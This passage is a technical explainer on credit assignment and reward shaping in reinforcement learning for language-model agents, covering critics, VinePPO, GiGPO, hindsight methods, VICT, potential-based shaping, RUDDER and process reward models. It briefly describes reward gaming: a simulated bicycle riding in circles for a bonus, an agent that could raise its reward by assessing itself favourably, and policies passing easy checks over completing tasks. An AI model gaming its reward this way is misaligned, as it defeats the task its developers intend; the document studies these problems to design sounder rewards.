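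| Exact critic, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At λ = 1, the critic removes the noise from earlier choices, since its prediction already includes them. This halves the average variance but doesn't reduce the variance for the first choice. Lowering λ also removes noise from later choices. At λ = 0, every estimate is exactly 1/4, as it would be if each choice had its own reward and baseline.

However, an exact critic for this task must encode the right answer to every question, which is what the policy has to learn. The algorithm could obtain this critic by solving the linear equations from about 100 episodes, but the solution would also give the best policy directly. Critics are more useful when recognising a good situation is easier than working out how to reach one, or when what the critic learns from one episode applies to many others.

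### What a wrong critic does

At the start of training, the critic's predictions carry little information. If it predicts 50 in every situation until the score arrives, every prediction error except the last is zero. With λ = 0, only the hundredth choice gets an update. With λ = 0.95, the expected update for the first choice is 0.6 percent of its proper size, because the weight on the final score is 0.95⁹⁹. With λ = 1, the expected update is correct for every choice.

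A critic can also push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose it is exact except on the first question, where its predictions are 1 too low after the right answer and 1 too high after the wrong one, and that it corrects itself k steps later. The right answer then produces an immediate prediction error of −1/2, followed by a correction of +1 with weight λᵏ. Its estimated advantage averages

λᵏ − 1/2

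when it should be +1/2. At λ = 0, the estimate always has the wrong sign. At λ = 0.95, it is 90 percent of the correct size if the correction comes one step later, but it has the wrong sign if the correction takes 14 steps or more. The policy would then learn the wrong answer, although the reward still pays for the right one.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance because more data averages out noise, but a biased update can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data. They also update the policy before the critic to avoid a related problem. If the critic had already fitted the latest episodes perfectly, its prediction errors would all be zero and the policy would learn nothing from those episodes.

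A wrong critic differs from a wrong reward because the critic's predictions don't count towards the return, and retraining it on new outcomes can correct its errors if its network can represent the true values. If a developer rewarded the wrong answer to the first question, the policy would learn to give that answer even with a perfect critic and unlimited data.

### Critics on long chains of reasoning

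In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked how well critics work when a language model solves mathematics problems step by step. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, rewarding correct final answers. To find the true value at a given step, they had the model finish the solution 256 times from that point and counted how often it succeeded.

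The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value only 65 percent of the time by the end of training, and less often before that. When Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic identified the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. They suggest this is because early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied.

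The critic explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in returns, so it did not look undertrained by the usual measure. Both findings can be true if most of that variance comes from differences between problems. A critic that has learned which problems are hard can predict the result well without being able to tell a good step from a bad one. Such a critic is little better for credit assignment than the group average that GRPO uses, and it uses far more memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and the data needed to train it take up 112 gigabytes.

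### Restarting from intermediate points

VinePPO replaces the critic with averages over sampled continuations. A language model can resume a solution from any point, given the text so far. At the start of each reasoning step, VinePPO generates K continuations, nine by default, and uses their average reward as the value of that point. The advantage of a step is the average after it minus the average before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The policy does not learn directly from the extra continuations.

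These estimates are unbiased for any K, but noisy. When the chance of success is one half, a single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average of nine continuations has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.24.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and other methods on MATH and the easier GSM8K, using DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B. Each method trained on 64 attempts per question. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets. Its extra continuations made each round of training up to twice as slow as PPO for the larger model and up to five times as slow for the smaller one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates. It took 2.8 times fewer updates and about two thirds of the time with the larger model, and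 9 times fewer updates and a third of the time with the smaller one. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy and shortened the total time.

Comparing VinePPO with PPO isolates the effect of credit assignment, since the two methods differ only in how they estimate values. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO is less controlled. All three methods trained on the same number of attempts, but VinePPO used extra computing time to generate continuations. With that extra time, GRPO and RLOO could have trained on more attempts.

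In the hundred-choice task, running nine continuations from every point would take as many choices as about 455 complete episodes and would reduce the average variance ninefold, from 6.2 to 0.69. With the same number of choices, running 455 more ordinary episodes would reduce it more than 450-fold. Restarting is more promising in mathematics, where a solution to a MATH problem has only about 5 to 20 steps. Good problems are also scarce, and VinePPO had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that a system starting from random behaviour should use its computing for more episodes, while a model that is already capable gains more from accurate updates.

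Later methods use fewer restarts. Zhang describes two in a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment published up to July 2026. SPO divides a solution into longer segments where the reasoning moves from one subproblem to another, and estimates one advantage per segment. TEMPO branches only at decision points and passes the results back up the tree. Zhang also notes that feeding text back into a model may not restore its exact internal state, which adds some noise to all such comparisons.

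### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Restarting is harder for agents that use tools. The algorithm would have to restore the files, browser session or database as well as the text, and Zhang notes that resetting such an environment can take seconds to minutes. Some environments, such as live websites, can't be restored at all. Uniform credit is also more wasteful in long agent tasks, because a few decisions, such as which tool to use, often determine the result, while most other actions are routine.

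GiGPO, which *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced, avoids restarts by looking for natural ones. When an agent makes several attempts at the same task, some of them pass through the same state, such as the same web page or the same room. GiGPO groups the actions that the agent took from that state and compares the returns that followed. As *State2State* (2026) explains, the advantage of a step is then

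A = A_episode + ω A_step

where A_episode is the usual comparison of whole attempts, A_step is the comparison within the same state and ω sets its weight. In the version that *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trains with, A_step uses the mean and standard deviation of the returns within the state's group.

For example, suppose five of eight attempts at a household task reach the same closed fridge. In two of them the agent opens it, and both succeed. In the other three it walks away, and one succeeds. The average return from this state is 0.6, so opening the fridge scores +0.4 both times, while walking away scores +0.4 once and −0.6 twice. Opening the fridge scores higher on average, whatever happened before the agent got there. Luck after the choice still affects the scores, as it does with an exact critic at λ = 1.

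The method needs no critic or extra attempts, but it does need states to repeat. If none do, A_step is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. This limits the method in complex environments, where small differences can make equivalent states look distinct. The method can also group states that differ in important ways. For example, if two attempts reach the same checkout page but only one has checked the price, a comparison based on the page alone would treat their states as equivalent.

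### Credit in hindsight

A different approach starts from the outcome and works backwards. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, ask how relevant an action was to an outcome that the agent later reached. For a pass-or-fail task, let h(a|s) be the probability that the policy took action a in situation s, given that the episode succeeded. Bayes' rule gives

h(a|s) / π(a|s) = Q(s,a) / V(s)

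If the policy takes an action 20 percent of the time in a given situation, but 40 percent of the time in the episodes that go on to succeed, the ratio is 2 and the action doubles the chance of success. An action that is as common in the successful episodes as it is overall has a ratio of 1 and an advantage of zero, however lucky or unlucky the rest of the episode was.

The difficulty is estimating h. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this is a supervised learning problem, in which a model learns to predict the action from the situation and what came later, but leaves open how to do this efficiently with limited data.

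*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to estimate how much each action mattered, instead of training a separate model. The method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action in the episode. It divides this probability by the average for all the actions in the episode, limits the ratio to a fixed range and multiplies it by the discounted final reward. HCAPO then normalises the result and adds it to GRPO's advantage as a step-level term. Because the model only scores existing text, the extra work takes about 8 percent of training time.

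The shortcut weakens the connection with the theory because it divides by the average for other actions instead of the action's own probability before the outcome is known. A routine action with a probability of 0.95 both before and after the outcome is known has a true ratio of 1, but in an episode where the average is 0.6, the shortcut gives it a ratio of about 1.6. Also, if failed attempts earn zero, multiplying by the reward makes all their hindsight values zero, so the method can't identify the good steps in a failed attempt.

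Zhang objects more generally that knowing the outcome does not separate luck from causation. Suppose an agent's action always matches some hidden fact about its environment, and the agent always succeeds. The record doesn't show whether the other action would have done better or worse under the same hidden conditions, so no analysis of the record can determine even the sign of the action's effect. Restoring the situation and trying both actions would settle it. Several methods from 2026 approximate this by branching partway through an agent task and comparing attempts that share the same beginning. CRAFT reuses such sibling attempts for local comparisons, APPO chooses influential points at which to branch, and AT²PO calculates the advantage of each turn from a search tree. These methods provide more direct evidence about an action, but they require more episodes and an environment that the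 algorithm can copy.

### Tracing credit through the final check

A program that checks whether an agent has succeeded usually tests several facts and combines the results into one score. For a flight booking, it might test whether the agent completed the booking, chose the right route and stayed within budget. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the separate checks to assign credit.

VICT first recalculates the score, without running the agent again, to find a small set of parts that explains it. If an attempt did better than its group, these are parts whose failure would have lowered the score. If it did worse, they are parts whose repair would have raised it. VICT then searches the log for the actions that changed each fact, revealed it or committed the agent to it, and adds a limited correction to the GRPO advantage of those actions. If the log doesn't link a part to an action,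 VICT makes no correction for that part. An agent that searches well and then buys the wrong product can therefore still get credit for the search.

Li and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop requires the agent to find and buy a product that matches a description. The figures are success rates in percent.

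| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Random links between parts and actions | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Credit only for the committing action | 86.1 | 75.4 |
| Separate reward for each part | 88.6 | 78.2 |
| Full VICT | 93.7 | 83.6 |

Almost all of the improvement disappears when the links are random, so the improvement depends on crediting the right actions. Simply rewarding each part produces about two thirds of the full gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using more of the information in the final check, and the rest from directing that information to particular steps.

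Someone has to write the code that exposes the parts, which took 6.5 to 11.5 hours and 118 to 238 lines per benchmark. The method also added 12 to 17 percent to training time on ALFWorld and WebShop. It doesn't suit tasks where a learned model makes an overall judgement, or where the agent fails mainly because it never finds a good approach.

### The same reward, a different estimate

All these methods evaluate individual steps, but the training objective is still to raise the final score. The step-level information affects only how the algorithm divides credit for that score. Rewarding each part of the final check separately changes the objective, because a policy could then get a higher return by passing the easy parts than by completing the task.

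In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have an agent write a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the episode's reward, and a negative one subtracts 0.1. This does change the objective, since an agent can raise its reward by assessing itself favourably. They therefore introduce the extra reward only after 40 training steps and phase it out between steps 70 and 80, so that the agent finishes training on the true outcome alone.

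Even when the reward is unchanged, a biased advantage estimate can keep the policy from learning to maximise it. VinePPO's estimates are unbiased, as are those from generalised advantage estimation at λ = 1, but setting λ below 1 introduces bias if the critic is inaccurate. HCAPO and VICT add corrections that can shift the average update, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In each case, the remedy is to estimate the advantage more accurately rather than change the reward.

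### How much finer credit helps

Several papers report results on ALFWorld and WebShop using the same two Qwen2.5 models, so their methods can be roughly compared. The table gives success rates in percent. SALT, another recent method, builds a graph of the attempts to separate the steps they share from those where they diverge.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
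|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| SALT | 85.2 | 77.8 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| VICT | 91.0 | 93.7 | 81.7 | 83.6 |

GiGPO, HCAPO and VICT beat GRPO by 13 to 18 points on ALFWorld and by 7 to 25 on WebShop. PPO, which uses a critic, did slightly better than GRPO with the larger model but much worse with the smaller one. SALT's large gain on ALFWorld with the smaller model disappeared with the larger one. The difference between HCAPO and GiGPO is within the variation between training runs.

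The baselines are less reliable than they look in the table. Tan and colleagues copied the results for GRPO, PPO and GiGPO from earlier papers, and the same GRPO and GiGPO figures appear in the VICT comparison. When Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model with GRPO themselves, it reached 83.6 percent on ALFWorld, six points above the copied figure. Differences in set-up could explain the discrepancy, but it is large compared with the gaps between the newer methods.

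Zhang's survey found similar weaknesses across the field. Of the 42 papers it examined in detail, 40 compared their method with one that gives every step in an episode the same credit, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget in their comparisons. Only 10 repeated the training to measure how much results vary, and 21 reported no uncertainty. The papers also use such different tasks and models that Zhang declines to rank the methods.

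According to Zhang, no paper has yet systematically tested whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for finer credit assignment or for more attempts with GRPO. Zhang conjectures that finer credit assignment becomes more worthwhile as episodes get longer. But researchers have mostly tested these methods on tasks of 5 to 30 turns, while software-engineering agents often take 50 to 100 turns or more.

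## Shaping: adding rewards along the way

Developers can also speed up learning by adding small rewards for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with a system that had to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The system learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected the reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

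A *shaping reward* is an extra reward meant to guide learning. Murphy gives a similar example, in which a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Better credit assignment would not fix either problem, because the unwanted behaviour does earn the bonus.

### A loop with a bonus and with a potential

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple numerical version of the bicycle's problem. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. The direct route from position 1 takes three moves between positions and then enters the goal, for a return of 97.

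If we now add a bonus of 3 for every move to the right between positions, a step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1 instead of −2. If an episode can last up to 102 moves, the best policy is to go back and forth 49 times and enter the goal on the last move. Without a limit, another round trip always increases the total reward, so finishing is never optimal.

The remedy is to subtract as much reward for a move away from the goal as the bonus adds for a move toward it. For example, the four positions can have scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal a score of 0, with the change in score added to the reward for each move. The reward is then 2 for a move to the right, −4 for a move to the left, and 100 − 9 = 91 for the move into the goal.

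| Behaviour | Original reward | With a plain bonus | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step right and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| 49 laps, then the goal | −1 | 155 | −1 |

### Why a potential is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works for any set of scores. Let Φ(s), the *potential*, be a number for each situation s, and let γ be the discount factor. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

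F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then optimal without it, and vice versa.

To see why, add up the shaped rewards over an episode of T steps:

G′ = Σ γᵗ [r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)]

The potential of each intermediate situation appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and both terms carry the same power of γ. They cancel, which leaves the formula given in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022):

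G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the middle term disappears and G′ = G − Φ(s_0). The policy has no influence on the starting situation, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This also means that a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Starting the sum from a later situation gives

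Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

so the potential shifts the values of all the actions in a situation equally and their advantages stay the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other form is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Without discounting, the reason is that two routes between the same situations can receive different total bonuses if the added reward does not come from a potential. In some environment, the route with the smaller bonus will be slightly better under the original reward, and the difference in bonuses will reverse the choice. A developer who knows the environment can sometimes rule this out. For example, rewarding a bicycle's forward motion does no harm on a track with one route and no way to turn round.

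Even a constant bonus for every step can change the best policy. Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that such a bonus is harmless only if all possible episodes from a given situation have the same length. Adding 2 to every move in the loop above would change each move's reward from −1 to +1, and the agent would again do best by delaying.

### Where an episode ends

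The condition that the potential is zero at the end matters most when episodes can end in different ways. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 for passing its tests, and the potential is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the work is done. One policy passes 30 percent of the time and otherwise leaves nothing useful. Another always does 90 percent of the work and never passes. If the agent keeps its rewards for progress, the first policy averages 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.6 and the second averages 0.9. Setting the potential to zero at the end cancels those rewards and restores the correct averages of 0.3 and 0.

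Knox gives a similar example from autonomous driving. A car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing totals 3, while a car that stays parked earns 0. If the progress rewards came from a potential, the crash would also cancel those 4 points, and the total would be −1. Of nine published reward functions for which Knox could make this comparison, seven ranked a drive that crashes halfway above staying parked.

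Of 19 papers on autonomous driving, 13 used shaping rewards. Knox could fully reconstruct the rewards in eight of those, and none of the eight used a recognised safe shaping method. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping the reward.

### What the learner gains

The added rewards sum to a constant, so they can help only by arriving before the outcome. Some algorithms, such as REINFORCE, make no use of this earlier timing. In REINFORCE, shaping only lowers the return from each step onward by Φ(s_t). *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that this has the same effect as subtracting a baseline that depends on the situation.

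In the hundred-choice task, using the exact value as the potential therefore has the same effect as an exact critic at λ = 1. It halves the average variance but doesn't help with the first choice. An undiscounted potential has no effect on GRPO. Every attempt in a group starts from the same situation, so Φ(s_0) is the same for all of them and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

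A learner that looks only a short way ahead gains much more. In the loop, moves to the left and right both earn −1 under the original reward, so the next reward does not show which is better. With the scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move to the right earns 2 and a move to the left earns −4. The ideal potential is the best return possible from each position, which is 97, 98, 99 and 100. Each move to the right then earns exactly 0 and each move to the left earns −2, so an agent that considers only the next reward will choose correctly.

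The same is true of algorithms that use a critic's next prediction, such as generalised advantage estimation with a low λ. With the exact potential, even an untrained critic that predicts zero everywhere gives the correct slope for each of the hundred choices at λ = 0, but constructing that potential, like constructing an exact critic, requires already knowing the expected return from every state.

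Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made the connection with value estimates precise. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each situation, and after every step it adjusts one entry in proportion to its prediction error. With shaping, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Grouping each Φ with the Q next to it gives the error of an unshaped learner whose estimates are all higher by Φ. Given the same experience, the two learners therefore make the same adjustments, and they behave identically as long as they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a situation. The potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each situation. If the estimates are stored in a table, the developer can enter that guess at the start and leave the reward unchanged.

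### How much exploration a good guess saves

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) worked out how such a guess reduces the data needed. They studied an algorithm that explores by adding bonuses for actions it has rarely tried. The developer supplies a rough estimate of the best return possible from each situation, and the true best return is never more than β times this estimate. The algorithm uses the estimate to set the size of the exploration bonuses and to cap its own predictions at β times the estimate, but doesn't add the estimate to the reward.

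The cap lets the algorithm ignore whole regions of the environment. Suppose the best return from a junction in a maze is 0.9, the estimate for the left-hand corridor is 0.2, and β is 2. Going left can then earn at most 0.4, so the algorithm soon stops going left and never explores what lies beyond. In the main term of the regret bound, the number of situations therefore includes only those that the estimate could not rule out.

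The estimate also replaces one factor of the horizon in that term with β times its largest value. For a 100-step task with a single reward of at most 1, that factor could be 2 instead of 100. However, part of this reduction comes from telling the algorithm that the total reward cannot exceed 1.

In simulated mazes, the method helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the estimate ruled out the other half. It helped less in a corridor with only one way to go. Moderate errors in the estimate made little difference, but large ones slowed learning where only a few paths led to the goal. Gupta and colleagues made their estimates by multiplying the true best returns by random factors, so the experiments don't show how to get a good estimate.

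### Redistributing the outcome with RUDDER

A system can learn the guess from the outcomes of earlier episodes. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed such a method for tasks with long delays. They prove that when an algorithm learns each prediction from the next one, the number of updates it needs to correct its initial errors can grow exponentially with the delay. Averaging full returns avoids this bias, but a delayed reward can increase the variance of exponentially many estimates.

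Both problems would disappear if the rewards after an action's immediate reward always averaged zero. The algorithm could then compare actions by their average immediate reward. RUDDER approximates this by training a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the final score throughout an episode. The reward for each step is the change in the prediction, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the actual score.

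With accurate predictions, the coding agent that failed after reproducing a bug and deleting a file would receive +0.19 for reproducing the bug and −0.45 for deleting the file. The initial prediction of 0.31 and a final correction of −0.05 bring the total to zero, the actual score. Even poor predictions don't change which policy is best, because each episode keeps its original total.

This is very close to potential-based shaping, with a prediction based on the whole history as the potential. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that ordinary shaping can still be exponentially slow because it leaves the original reward at the end. That is fair for a fixed potential that predicts the outcome badly. But if the potential were the policy's exact value, the last shaping term would cancel the expected final reward, and later rewards would average zero under shaping too.

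The RUDDER paper compared its method with several forms of potential-based shaping on a grid where an episode lasted 20 moves but only the first two affected the return. The correct pair of moves gave a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gave 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the correct pair exponentially faster than the shaping methods did.

The gains were less dramatic on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 and had higher final scores on 29. If each method were equally likely to score higher on any given game, RUDDER would come out ahead on at least 29 about a quarter of the time. The improvement was clearer on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling. They warn that the extra network takes time to train, has trouble with very long episodes and can produce spurious rewards.

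### Asking a language model what matters

RUDDER has to learn from outcomes alone which features of a situation matter. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gets this information from a language model. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and writes a program that converts each situation and action into a few relevant factors. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, these include its height and stability. A neural network then turns the factors into step rewards, and training adjusts the network so that the step rewards add up to the episode's total reward, much as in the least-squares method of Efroni and colleagues.

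On the humanoid task, the programs reduced 376 numbers describing the situation to between five and six factors on average. The average correlation with the true step reward was 0.20 for the original numbers and 0.49 for the factors. On each of the four tasks examined, at most 40 percent of the language model's first programs ran without errors. Running each program on sample situations and returning the error messages to the model raised this to 100 percent.

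The method learned faster than earlier redistribution methods on four simulated robot tasks and did better on six tasks with teams of 6 to 30 agents. On some tasks it beat training on the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors such as stability, which the true reward does not measure directly. The comparison scored both policies by their true return, so these factors must have made it easier to learn to maximise that return.

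This method trains the policy on the fitted rewards alone, without the correction that RUDDER adds at the end, so the best policy may change if the program leaves out something important. The theoretical analysis assumes that the factors contain everything needed to determine the true reward.

### Rewarding steps that resemble past successes

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, compare past successes with past failures. To the outcome reward they add

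c log [w⁺(s,a) / w⁻(s,a)]

where w⁺ is the fraction of successful episodes in which the policy took action a in situation s at that step, w⁻ is the same fraction for failed episodes, and c sets the size of the bonus. An action that appears in 30 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures earns c × log 3, or about 1.1c. With the percentages reversed, it loses the same amount. A limit on the logarithm keeps rare actions from earning extreme rewards.

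Because this bonus is not generally a difference of potentials, its safety depends on an assumption about the environment. Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the outcome reward if the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The assumption matters because it means an action that once led to success can do so again, whereas in a random environment the record might favour a risky action that succeeded by luck. The proof also uses exact counts, while the practical method estimates the ratio with a neural network trained to distinguish the steps of successful episodes from those of failed ones.

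They tested the method on π0, a robot-control model with 3.3 billion parameters, in four simulated tasks that it initially completed 10 to 30 percent of the time. With it, training reached 90 percent success in about half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone. On a real robot arm, a different policy passed 80 percent success on three tasks. Outcome-only training failed to improve that policy on two of them. Each success rate came from 20 trials, so the standard error at 80 percent is about 9 percentage points.

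If the record contains no successes, the bonus is the same for every action, so it gives no guidance. Tsao and colleagues therefore supplied 200 successful demonstrations in a test that started from a success rate of zero. The method then did much better than outcome-only training, but no better than an established method that learns by imitating demonstrations.

### A guarantee about the best policy only

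All shaping requires some idea of what counts as progress. The developer can supply it as a distance to the goal or a count of completed subgoals. It can also come from a language model, from past outcomes, or from a learned process reward model that grades each step. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that the size of a potential matters as well as its pattern, and that testing different options uses some of the experience that shaping is supposed to save.

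A bad potential does not change the best policy, but it can prevent the learner from finding it. Suppose the scores in the loop are reversed to 9, 6, 3 and 0. Each move to the right then gives a reward of −4, and each move to the left gives +2. The direct route still has the highest return, 88, but these rewards discourage a learner that has rarely reached the goal from moving right. If training stops then, the policy may be useless even though the theorem holds. Wiewiora's equivalence implies the same risk, because starting values that are too low can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions.

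Even good potentials can speed up learning only slightly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping rewards. The main advantage of potential-based shaping was that the added rewards were easier to tune, because the results depended much less on their size.

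## Process rewards: scoring the steps

A *process reward* is a reward for the quality of an intermediate step. For language models, these rewards usually come from a *process reward model*, a second network that reads a partial solution and scores its latest step. Unlike potential-based rewards, these scores don't necessarily cancel out by the end of the episode, so they can change which policy is best.

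### Where the scores come from

One way to train a process reward model is to have people grade the steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. The graders marked each step as right, wrong or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The model then learned to predict the marks.

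*Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced the graders with sampling. A language model continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and a program checks the final answers. The "soft" label for a step is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. The "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. *Math-Shepherd* trains a network on these labels, which can then score new solutions without further sampling. VinePPO also estimates values from sampled continuations, but it keeps sampling them throughout training.

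Hard labels are easy to collect but often misleading. With eight continuations, a wrong step from which the model recovers 20 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of being labeled right. A sound step on a difficult problem, from which the model succeeds 10 percent of the time, has a 43 percent chance of being labeled wrong.

Even when perfect, human labels and sampled labels measure different things, which matters a great deal when the scores are used as rewards. A human label describes the step itself, while a sampled label describes how likely a particular policy is to succeed from that point. A step that restates the question is correct, so a human grader accepts it, but it doesn't change the chance of success. An arithmetic slip that the model nearly always corrects two lines later is wrong, but it barely lowers that chance.

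### Ranking answers and training on the scores

Developers can use a process reward model in two ways. They can generate many answers to a question and keep the one with the best scores, which leaves the policy unchanged. They can also train the policy with the scores as rewards, so that it learns to produce whatever scores well.

Much of the enthusiasm for process reward models comes from an experiment on ranking solutions. Lightman and colleagues used a model based on GPT-4 to generate up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. A process reward model predicted the probability that each step was correct, and they multiplied these probabilities to score each solution. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. Choosing with an *outcome reward model*, which learns only from final answers, gave 72.4 percent, and taking the most common answer gave 69.6 percent.

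The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of label. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which the large process reward model labelled the same solutions in different ways, and step labels still gave better results. They did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how it would behave if rewarded for high scores.

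An earlier study, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), did train models with both kinds of feedback, using supervised and reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Feedback on final answers alone led to about the same rate of wrong answers as feedback on the steps, and needed fewer labels. But among solutions with a correct final answer, those from models trained only on outcomes contained more mistakes in their reasoning. Getting the reasoning right required either step feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. The study's best results cut wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent, and faulty reasoning behind right answers from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

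They also found that an outcome reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, agreed more often with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. It had apparently learned to check steps to some degree from outcomes alone. Several later methods try to make use of this.

### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of a correct answer. It measures that chance with a *prover*, a policy that takes over after the step and tries to finish the solution. A step that raises the prover's success rate from 30 to 50 percent receives a reward of 0.2, and a restatement of the question receives none.

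The prover can be a different policy from the one in training. A very strong prover recovers from almost any mistake and a very weak one always fails, so in either case the success rate hardly changes between steps and every step earns about zero. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover weaker than the policy could still help, and that a good choice was the policy itself, given a few attempts at finishing and credited with the best one. In their experiments with Gemma models on mathematics problems, training with these rewards reached the accuracy of outcome-based training with a fifth to a sixth as many samples, and the final accuracy was more than 6 percent higher.

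The reward for a step is the prover's advantage. When only the text changes, this is potential-based shaping with the prover's value as the potential, so the step rewards add up to the actual result minus a constant and the best policy stays the same. Jia and colleagues prove a general version that allows for a random environment. For any prover μ, the expected total of its advantages under a policy π is the expected return of π minus that of μ. The policy that maximizes the expected total advantage therefore also maximizes the expected return, even if the prover is poor.

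An alternative is to reward each step with Q, the prover's chance of success after the step, instead of the change in that chance. *Math-Shepherd* and several other methods produce labels of this kind. Jia and colleagues constructed a task in which the policy that maximises these rewards falls short of the best return by at least a third of the maximum.

A two-step task shows why. At the first step, the policy chooses between a familiar method and a new one. The familiar method succeeds 60 percent of the time, whatever the policy does next. The new method always succeeds if the policy finishes it properly. The prover can't do that and would always fail with the new method, so it uses the familiar one.

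| Method | Actual chance of success, finished properly | Total of Q | Total of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| New | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

Adding up the Q-values ranks the familiar method higher because it counts that method's early chance of success twice. Adding up the advantages gives the correct order. The new method's advantage is −0.6 at the first step, because the prover would fail from there, and +1.0 at the second, for a total of 0.4.

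In practice the advantages are estimates. If their typical (root-mean-square) error is e, and C again measures how well the data cover the steps, Jia and colleagues' argument limits the loss in return to about 2H√C × e. For H = 10 steps, C = 2 and e = 0.05, the limit is 1.4, which is no guarantee if the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. An error of about 0.01 would lower the limit to 0.28. That is a demanding standard, since the critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined was often off by more than 0.05.

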